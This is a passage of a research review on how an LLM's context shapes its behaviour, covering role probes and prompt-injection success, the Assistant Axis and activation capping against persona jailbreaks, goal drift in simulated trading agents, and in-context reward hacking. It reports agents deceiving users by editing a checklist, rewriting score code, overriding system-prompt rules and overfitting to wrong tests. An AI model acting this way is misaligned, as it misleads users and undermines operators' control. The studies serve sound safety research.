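### Role probes

Ye and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model that obeys tool text has mistaken where that text came from, so they trained linear probes to predict a text's role from the model's activations. In real conversations, text in user tags usually sounds like a user, so a probe trained on conversations could learn the style and ignore the tags. The researchers therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five versions of each, wrapped in system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool tags. Because the words were identical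 in all five, a probe could tell them apart only by how the tags changed the activations for the words inside them.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model. The model's reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning on average with the correct tags, and 83 per cent without any tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user text. The probe had not been trained on text in this style, so the style itself must push the vectors in the same direction as a reasoning tag does.

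The pattern held in 200 further conversations and in four open models with about 20 to 120 billion weights. When the researchers moved users' messages into tool tags, the messages still scored 76 to 88 per cent as user text and never more than 20 per cent as tool text.

In gpt-oss-20b, whether text scored as system text depended on its position. Untagged text at the start of the context scored close to 100 per cent, but a real system prompt with correct tags scored only about 5 per cent when it began at the 100th token. This may help explain why models don't reliably rank system instructions above a user's. In 160 prompts where the two conflicted, the probe's scores were a better predictor than prompt length of which instruction the model would follow.

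In 1,000 agent trials with gpt-oss-20b, prompt injections succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the measured confusion between tool and user text was lowest and 70 per cent when it was highest. Ye and colleagues varied the text, not the activations, so they can't rule out that some wordings both resemble a user's message and work better for another reason.

### Tags still leave a trace

The tag may still have affected the vector even when the probe gives the wrong role a high score. Suppose that only two roles exist, user and tool, and that the probe's log odds for "user" are the sum of two effects, style and tag. A user's style adds 4, a user tag adds 2, and a tool tag subtracts 2. A user's message then scores 99.8 per cent in user tags (log odds of 6) and 88 per cent in tool tags (log odds of 2). The averages for gpt-oss-20b were 99.7 and 87.6 per cent, which is consistent with the tag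 having a real effect, but a smaller one than the style.

If so, tags should matter more when the style is neutral. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested 25 open-weight models by placing the same short, neutral descriptions in assistant, user and system messages. In 13 models, including both gpt-oss models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. When asked who had written the message, seven of these 13 models identified the assistant version as their own, while none of the other 12 did. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 77 per cent for assistant messages and at most 7 per cent for user or system messages.

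Unlike Ye and colleagues, they also altered the activations. In six of the models that recognised their own messages, they found the eight directions in each layer that best separated assistant text from user text. They then replaced an assistant message's values along those directions with the values the same text had as a user message. After this edit, the models identified the message as their own at most 7 per cent of the time. The reverse edit made all six more likely to identify a user's message as their own, though in some cases only slightly. Neither edit stopped the models from multiplying two numbers or reporting a number from the message.

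The edits also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer would choose the secret number, so the right move depended on whether the user or the model had written it. In the models that could play the game, editing the same directions shifted whether they chose the number or guessed it. So some models use the source that the tags assign.

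This use of tags can depend on small formatting details. The chat template for Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block into assistant messages, and leaving it out cut the probability of "you" from 79 to 10 per cent when the model answered without reasoning first. It also depends on training, since two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture did not distinguish their own messages from others. The experiment did not include tool messages, where a reliable mark would help most to prevent prompt injection.

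### The Assistant Axis

Text in the context can also change the character that a model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role. They also collected answers from each model as its ordinary self. After discarding the answers that did not fit the role, they averaged the activations over each role's answers and computed

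v = average for the ordinary assistant − average over all the roles

This direction, called the Assistant Axis, was close to the main direction along which the roles differed, with consultants and reviewers near the assistant's end and ghosts, bards and hermits near the other. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim a human or fictional identity. An axis taken from a fine-tuned model also affected versions that had only been pretrained. Steering them towards the assistant's end produced more descriptions of supportive jobs such as therapist. The assistant therefore seems to build on characters from the pretraining text, as the persona selection model proposes.

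To see how conversations move a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with other models playing the user for up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant's end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The researchers then grouped the users' messages by their effect.

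| Messages that kept the model near the assistant's end | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe its experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular author's voice |
| Practical questions about how to do something | Emotional disclosures from a vulnerable user |

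The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. The context can therefore move a model back towards the assistant's range as well as away from it. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal financial information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

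However, personas can also drift during coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured behaviour in much longer programming sessions and found persona drift across 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, and having the software summarise the context did not reliably undo it. The coding conversations of Lu and colleagues may have been too short to show this drift.

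### Capping the drift

The farther models were from the assistant's end, the more often they gave a harmful answer to the next question (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). However, models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, and only the demons were especially harmful.

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent harmful answers by setting a minimum position on the axis, which they call activation capping. If v has length one and τ is the minimum, each chosen layer replaces its vector h with

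h + max(τ − h·v, 0)·v

A minimum of 5 moves a vector at position 3 by 2 towards the assistant and leaves a vector at position 7 unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would push both. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change of prior, which further examples can outweigh. By contrast, a minimum holds along this one direction however long the context grows, although a prompt could still change behaviour through other directions.

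Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so a reduction of that size would still leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35 per cent. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so capping may do less well on new ones.

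In simulated conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusion that they had awakened it. All three models are small by current standards and answered without extended reasoning, so the method's effect on today's leading models is unknown. The axis is also only one way to measure character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction as a scale but doesn't treat it as unique. It identifies smaller components of the activations that shift a model between assistant and role-play, including some that are almost inactive when the model acts as an assistant.

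### An imitated voice and a quoted document

The role probes seem hard to reconcile with the finding that reckless advice in documents had almost no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and colleagues took that advice from answers to users' questions, so it presumably sounded like an assistant. In the four open models that Ye and colleagues probed, assistant-style text inside tool tags still scored 85 to 98 per cent as assistant text. If Gemini works the same way, it should have represented the documents as its own words and given similar advice.

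But a model that mistakes the source of a text won't necessarily act on it. The apparent source of an injected command affects whether the model obeys it, whereas a document with bad advice for somebody else contains no command to obey. Even when the advice was in Gemini's own earlier turns, it had little effect until the user asked for more of the same. Advice in tool results then worked about as well, as one would expect if the tags had little influence. The experiment thus separates the effect of continuation framing from the effect of who appears to be speaking.

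Function vectors may explain why presentation matters so much, because the attention heads that make a model carry out a demonstrated task respond to the prompt's form as well as its content. This is only an analogy for now, since Opiełka and colleagues studied relations such as antonyms, not advice.

The difference may also lie in the models. Grok's resistance to tool results suggests that its training may have given tags more weight. Outside researchers can't check this with probes because they can't access Grok's or Gemini's activations. A direct test would need an open model in which the framing makes a clear difference, which it did not in the models Liu and colleagues tested.

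## Simulated agents that drift from their goals over long tasks

An agent's own actions become part of its context, so after thirty steps the window holds thirty examples of its behaviour. These work like the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, except that nobody has checked them. On the Bayesian account, if the agent ignores an instruction once, the context then contains evidence that it is the kind of agent that ignores that instruction.

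Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. It differs from in-context reward hacking, where an agent raises a measured score at the expense of the real aim, and from persona drift, which *ContextEcho* measured in 57 real coding sessions. Researchers have studied goal drift mostly in simulations, where they can rerun a task with one part of the history changed.

### A fund manager with two goals

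Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The available stocks fell into two groups, one suited to each goal. At each step, representing one quarter, the agent received new prices and traded through simulated tools. The longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

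Other messages put pressure on the agent to pursue the opposite goal. They included news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but none of them directly told the agent to change its goal. To measure drift, Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right stocks in the baseline, and φ_e is the share in the test, then

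drift through actions = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if this is negative

An agent that invested 80 per cent of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. A second score, drift through inaction, measures the share of the final portfolio held in stocks the agent should have sold, again compared with the baseline.

All four models drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. Their drift scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, scored above 0.9 when the goal was profit. The scores fell sharply when the system prompt also called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely.

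In a harder version, the system prompt instructed the agents to pursue profit first, as a step towards the real goal of cutting emissions, and to return to that goal once the fund had reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its actions in 240 such runs. It drifted only slightly through inaction, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit (more than 90,000 tokens). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without pressure. Across the models, drift grew with the number of steps spent pursuing profit and was larger through inaction than through action.

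### Distance from the instruction or imitation of the history

An agent could drift in this way because the system prompt is far back in the context, or because it is imitating the dozens of profit-seeking trades it has just made. To test the effect of distance, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone can't explain much of it. However, a repeated token is easier to ignore than 60,000 tokens of trading.

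To test imitation, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's earlier replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless examples, and it tended to be greater in the models that had drifted more in the original experiment. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. The test is also indirect, because an agent that imitates gibberish can't call its trading tools and so gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal.

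In a third test, the models continued each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less after a history by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than after its own, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to drift through its actions after a history by GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever history they continued.

Imitation would also explain why pressure alone did little harm once the system prompt was emphatic. An agent that starts well and repeats its earlier behaviour will keep pursuing its goal, so imitation becomes a problem only when the task requires the agent to change what it is doing.

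### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading simulation with newer models. They changed the score so that it describes the portfolio at a given step and can return to zero if the agent recovers:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

A portfolio of only the right stocks scores 0, an even split scores 0.5, and a portfolio of only the wrong stocks scores 1.

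Over 30 steps under pressure to abandon profit, GPT-4o mini drifted as before. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not drift, apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue for ten steps from a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and the drift generally got worse. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but often failed to return to it fully.

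| History inherited from GPT-4o mini | Models that consistently returned to zero drift |
|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| 16 steps with a temporary goal, then 10 more | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| 32 steps with a temporary goal, then 10 more | GPT-5.1 |

Only GPT-5.1 resisted in all three cases. When the other models failed after the longest history, they often failed only partially, investing new money correctly but not selling the stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including existing holdings.

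These results show that a test starting from an empty context can miss a weakness that appears when an agent takes over someone else's work. They don't show how common the problem is. In the pressure experiment, every model inherited the same history, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The same group also tested whether a model's own history could outweigh a new system prompt. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers replaced the system prompt with one that made low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched.

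Obeying the system prompt when it directly conflicts with the user doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a misleading history. Menon and colleagues tested which instruction models favour by putting the profit goal in the system prompt and a direct instruction to minimise emissions in the user's first message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had drifted in most of the other experiments. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, yet they had resisted drift better than Qwen. With so few models, these results are weak evidence about the size of any correlation between obeying the system prompt and resisting drift.

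The results were different in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first in the queue. Pressure came from patients' deaths and from messages urging the agent to put the most serious cases first. The drift score was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. When the models took over a queue that had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover well. When they inherited a change of goal, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning failed to recover fully. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may be why recovery was easier. A model might also have a prior tendency for or against putting insured patients first, so a low score here measures obedience more than good judgement.

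### Self-conditioning

Long tasks would often fail even if an agent's mistakes did not affect its later steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of t faultless steps is pᵗ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, this chance falls below one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent after 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether accuracy per step also falls as errors accumulate in the context.

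Their task required almost no planning or memory. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

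The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They judged each answer by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, so an old error did not automatically count again. With a perfect history, models with more than 200 billion weights were almost as accurate at turn 100 as at the start. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate even the largest models became. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A longer context also lowered accuracy somewhat by itself, and larger models largely overcame that effect but not self-conditioning.

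Reasoning before answering did remove the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to reason. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or the models may solve each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier reasoning. Prompting models that lacked this training to write out their steps did not remove the effect.

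Models also kept going for longer when they saw only the most recent turns, presumably because fewer old mistakes remained in view. This works for a running total, where the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent that drops its early history may lose its instructions. Asking models to check their previous answers helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking used up the context window. Qwen3 models with reasoning gained little from it and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

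Self-conditioning also affects ordinary conversations. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns or in the user's question. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 38 per cent in mathematics and 40 per cent in coding. Raising the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14 per cent. Gemini could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, so a limited amount of reasoning may not prevent the drop. The coding test used problems that each model had already failed once, so the coding figure is a poor guide to everyday work. In small open models, reinforcement learning on conversations with planted mistakes improved performance in bad contexts by 43 to 60 per cent compared with the same training without the mistakes.

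Estimates of how often self-conditioning affects real agents are rough. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures resembled it, but they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives more precise figures, including a fall in task success from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent in drifting systems, but they come from a simulation that didn't run actual agents. The figures therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions and are very weak evidence about language models, whatever their statistical significance.

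### Recognising repeats and keeping count

A single accuracy score can hide different kinds of failure. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed 400 records, one per message, without reasoning. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers. The model's answers, including its mistakes, stayed in its context.

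Over 20 runs, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps, but its errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19 per cent per step in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second. It missed more repeats of codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, but was no worse at recognising those from 5 or 40 records earlier. It also mistook new codes for old ones 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first, over similar numbers of new codes. The accumulating codes may have interfered with one another, but the experiment can't separate this from the effects of time and length.

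Serval then changed one of the model's earlier counts to a number that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

This differs from self-conditioning as Sinha and colleagues measured it. A model that writes 111 after a planted 110 has added one correctly, and they would score that step as right. An error can therefore persist even if the model has no tendency to imitate mistakes, because it applies a rule correctly to a wrong starting number. Serval's task required the model to carry the count forward.

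Inserting irrelevant text before every step also made the model lose count in all 20 runs. In a shorter test of 200 steps, it lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text, but in none when a reminder of the exact count followed that text each time. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the right count for at least five steps, and four of those later lost it again. The repeated reminders worked because the surrounding software had the true count, which often won't be available in a real task. The results also come from one small model.

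### When cleaning the history makes things worse

If errors in an agent's history cause more errors, removing them may help, but it does not undo their effects outside the context, such as a wrong entry in a database.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value while filling in a plan, such as the wrong meal in a weekly menu. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from exact copies of each situation. With the history unedited, they got 50 per cent of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value, accuracy fell to 44 per cent, because the real plan still held the wrong value. Adding a truthful note about the mistake and the right value raised accuracy to 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent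 for a neutral note of the same length.

A model that merely copied values from its context should have done well with the rewritten history, where the correct value was present and the wrong one was gone. The models apparently also used the history as a record of what still needed doing. (The note was in a user message, so part of its benefit may have come from the user's greater authority.)

A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the message it received and whether the change was really there. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

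| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| "Success" | 28% | 49% |
| "Failure" | 45% | 38% |

In both situations the true message led to better results. In six of the eight models, the effect of the message clearly depended on the state of the database. Sinha and colleagues could safely correct or shorten the history because nothing outside the context depended on it. When a task has lasting effects, the software that summarises or repairs the history has to account for them.

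### Forgetting, stale facts and ambiguous goals

An agent may seem to drift through imitation when it has actually lost an instruction. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that software which condenses a long context can silently erase a constraint. A model can't follow a rule that is no longer in its context window, so this failure calls for better summaries rather than different training. But lost instructions can't explain the drift in Menon and colleagues' experiments, where many of the drifting models recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. The survey also describes Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model tested had some runs that collapsed into unproductive loops, with no clear connection to how full the context window was.

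An agent sometimes uses an outdated fact even though the current one is in its context window. Suppose a user sets a budget of £5,000 and later cuts it to £3,000, and the agent then books a venue for £4,000. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this state drift. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long conversations, with all the necessary evidence in the prompt. The model got 36 wrong, and two AI judges agreed that 16 of these errors were state drift. Human raters tended to assign fewer failures to this category, so the true share may be lower. Turning on the model's reasoning did not help in a test of 50 questions. An explicit, regularly updated list of the facts currently in force helped, much as the repeated reminder did in Serval's counting task.

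Ambiguous goals may explain some of the highest drift scores. A fund manager told only to "maximise profits" who then receives a series of emails from stakeholders worried about pollution might reasonably conclude that the firm wants something more complicated. In Arike and colleagues' simulation, clearer instructions removed much of the drift. Menon and colleagues found that after an inherited history, GPT-5-mini consistently returned fully to the right goal when the prompt explicitly mentioned existing holdings, but not when the prompt left them out. The clearer prompt made little difference for most of the other models.

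A model's existing preferences also affect how much it drifts. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and a series of 12 programming tasks. Comments in the code contained arguments for breaking the rule. One rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, and the comments contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini broke this rule in none of the ten runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth task. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

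This bears on the strong claim because the comments were in project files, which should have no authority over the system prompt. Some models still followed them over the system prompt, mostly when the comments appealed to something the models had already learned to value in training. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, since comments arguing for more useful data led it to break a rule that protected users' privacy. Violations often became more frequent over time, but the agents were both reading more comments and accumulating a longer history of their own actions. Saebo and colleagues say their experiments can't determine which caused the increase.

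### Stored preferences that change unrelated tasks

When an agent saves notes about its user, one conversation can affect many later ones. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes about a user's private life would change how an agent carried out professional tasks.

In all 105 scenarios, the agent gets no instruction to apply the preferences in the notes to its work. In one, the notes describe someone who likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue with a tool that offers "quick" or "comprehensive" validation. An agent affected by the notes chooses "quick", although a taste for skimming novels is no reason to skip checks on a company's data. Other scenarios involve traits such as thrift or risk tolerance, in fields including healthcare, finance and law.

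The researchers measured the share of important tool settings that were worse when the agent had notes than when it had none. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this share was 0.38 to 0.83 with notes about these traits and only 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes of similar length. Despite its name, this "tool drift" happened in a single step, so it doesn't require a long history of actions.

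These rates do not apply to everyday use, because an AI system had rewritten each scenario over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Dabas and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case test. Some of the notes also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers replaced them with notes about the same trait from other scenarios, which lacked the shared words, 85 per cent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent in GPT-5.4.

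They then used an AI scanner to search the descriptions of 6,062 real tools for settings that such notes might affect, and it flagged 10 per cent of the tools. The researchers wrote suitable notes for copies of 50 flagged tools, and GPT-5.2 changed a setting for the worse in 42 of them, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools. One change made a private software project public.

The effect resembles semantic leakage, in which a model told that a man likes yellow tends to say he drives a school bus, but here the association changes what the agent does. Measurements inside Llama 3.3 70B support the comparison with activation steering, since the notes shifted the model's activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave impatiently or thriftily. Steering in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases, so the original direction helps cause the error.

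Telling GPT-5.4 to judge whether each note was relevant and ignore those that weren't lowered its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral notes. A separate filter removed all the harmful notes in the benchmark, where private life and work were easy to tell apart. On 50 harder cases, it let through 10.3 per cent of the irrelevant notes and kept only 61 per cent of the relevant ones. One relevant note recorded that a user follows Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for planning meals because it implies that the user is vegetarian.

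## Feedback in the context and in-context reward hacking

An agent's context often contains feedback on its work, such as failed tests, a reviewer's rating or the number of people who shared a post. The agent can use this feedback to improve its work over several rounds without any change to its weights. If the feedback measures only part of what people want, the agent may improve that part at the expense of the rest, which is called in-context reward hacking.

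### Higher scores, worse results

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, define it by comparing an agent's history after the first round, h₁, with its history after a later round, hₜ. In-context reward hacking has occurred if

task score(hₜ) > task score(h₁) and safety score(hₜ) < safety score(h₁)

Suppose a museum has an agent rewrite a post about its late opening, and after each round the agent sees how many people responded. The scores below are invented.

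| Round | Post | Engagement | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The museum is open until nine on Friday. | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | Still on the sofa on a Friday? We're open until nine. | 35 | 7 |
| 3 | Only dull people stay in on Fridays. Prove you're not one. | 60 | 3 |

Between rounds 1 and 3, engagement rises from 20 to 60 and courtesy falls from 9 to 3, which meets the definition of in-context reward hacking. By the third round, the context contains evidence that a sharper tone gets more responses, although nobody asked for insults. Testing only the first round would not have revealed the problem.

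An agent can respond to feedback by rewriting its answer, which is called output refinement, or by changing its strategy, which is called policy refinement and often follows an error. For example, if a museum's account has reached its daily posting limit, the agent might post from an employee's private account instead. In a simulation with tools by Wan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10 per cent of runs without tool errors and in 32 per cent of runs with up to two. With up to three errors the rate fell to 8 per cent, perhaps because the agent gave up sooner. GPT-4's rate did not rise with the number of errors.

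### One model as author and judge

In-context reward hacking can also lower the quality of the work itself. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with each model acting as both author and judge of college application essays. They began with 23 essays by human writers. In each of five rounds, the judge gave comments and scores from 1 to 10, and the author revised the essay. Three human readers scored each version using the same criteria, and no reader saw two versions from the same series.

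GPT-3.5's scores as a judge rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both kept rising. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores improved in the later rounds. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the history, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on what was in the judge's context rather than on GPT-3.5's general taste in essays.

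Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. GPT-3.5's scores clearly diverged from the human ones when both roles saw the same number, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this, because these mixed settings contained more text than the setting with one round for both. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model with the same history misread the criteria in the same way, but they did not test this directly.

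The judge's earlier scores may also have influenced its later ones. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told eight models that a text was a revision and that the previous version had received a low score, which the researchers had chosen at random. Seven of the models then gave lower ratings than they did without this information. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average drop was 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. High earlier scores might similarly keep a judge's ratings up as the essays get worse, but the study tested only low ones. The essay judge also saw at least one earlier round in every setting, so this effect alone can't explain why sharing the same history mattered.

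### Reflection on a low score

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback could lead models to cheat even though they had been trained to be honest. In one task, the model had to report on a checklist of research work, some of it unfinished. It could earn a high score only by editing the checklist to make the user believe the work was complete. When the model scored low, the researchers showed it the score, asked it to reflect on how to do better and let it try again with the whole history in its context.

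GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 separate single attempts, but it cheated in 2 per cent of the series with reflection. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent. The fact that a series contains several attempts can't by itself explain GPT-4o mini's result. With no cheating in 10,000 attempts, the true rate per attempt is unlikely to exceed 0.03 per cent, and ten independent attempts at that rate would include cheating only 0.3 per cent of the time.

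In the most serious task, a model could rewrite the code that calculated its score. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini did so, even with reflection. The experiment shows that models can discover ways to cheat through feedback. But because honest work could not earn a high score in any of these tasks, the experiment does not show how often models would cheat if honest work could also earn one.

### Whether models follow the score

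Some researchers call this kind of improvement in-context reinforcement learning. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put a model's earlier answers and their numerical scores into its prompt. The answers improved as this history grew, even when the model had scored them itself. Song and colleagues concluded that language models can optimise a score without any change to their weights.

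But the scores may not be the cause of an improvement. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, kept the earlier attempts the same and changed only the scores. They tested six models on 60 programming problems, for 360 combinations of model and problem. In 213 combinations, earlier attempts with true scores did no better than an empty context. In 133, they helped, but reversed or random scores worked at least as well. In the remaining 14, they helped and did better than with either reversed or random scores. This count may understate the effect of the scores, because ties counted against them, and ties are likely on problems where a model already passes every test.

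Kwon and colleagues also found that Qwen-3.5-9B tended to copy programs in its context. Adding ten earlier programs without scores raised the share of new programs that matched one of them from 16.3 to 34.3 per cent. The share that copied the worst program rose from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent, and adding the true scores lowered it only to 2.5 per cent. This copying resembles self-conditioning in long tasks.

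The finding is compatible with the results on cheating because Kwon and colleagues deliberately left out written reflection. A model can learn from a low score only that its attempt went badly, whereas a reflection can contain a new plan. In-context reward hacking may therefore depend more on informative text than on the score.

In principle, reversing or removing the feedback also helps distinguish in-context reward hacking from goal drift, which doesn't require a score. If the agent behaves the same way after the change, it is probably imitating its history. If its behaviour follows the changed feedback, the feedback is having an effect of its own.

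### Correct programs and wrong tests

Programming tests are informative feedback because a failed test usually shows the output that the program should have produced. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, examined what happens when some tests are wrong. For each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests. In each round, the model saw one test that its program had failed, either correct or incorrect, and revised the program. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all the hidden tests, which were correct.

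| Model | First program | After one round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept improving from round to round when the tests were correct, so repeated revision alone was not the problem. GPT-5 often made a wrong change and then undid it when a correct test failed, whereas Claude's errors tended to accumulate. In one case, a wrong test treated 0 as a prime number, and the model added a special rule for 0. In most models, though, the most common failure was to reinterpret the whole problem to fit the wrong test, which is harder for a reviewer to spot than a special rule.

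Reinforcement learning on programming problems raised the number of such cases in Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855. Adding wrong tests to the training, while still rewarding only correct programs, reduced the number to 85. After eight rounds of partly wrong feedback, accuracy was 50.5 per cent with the wrong tests in training and 41.4 per cent without them.

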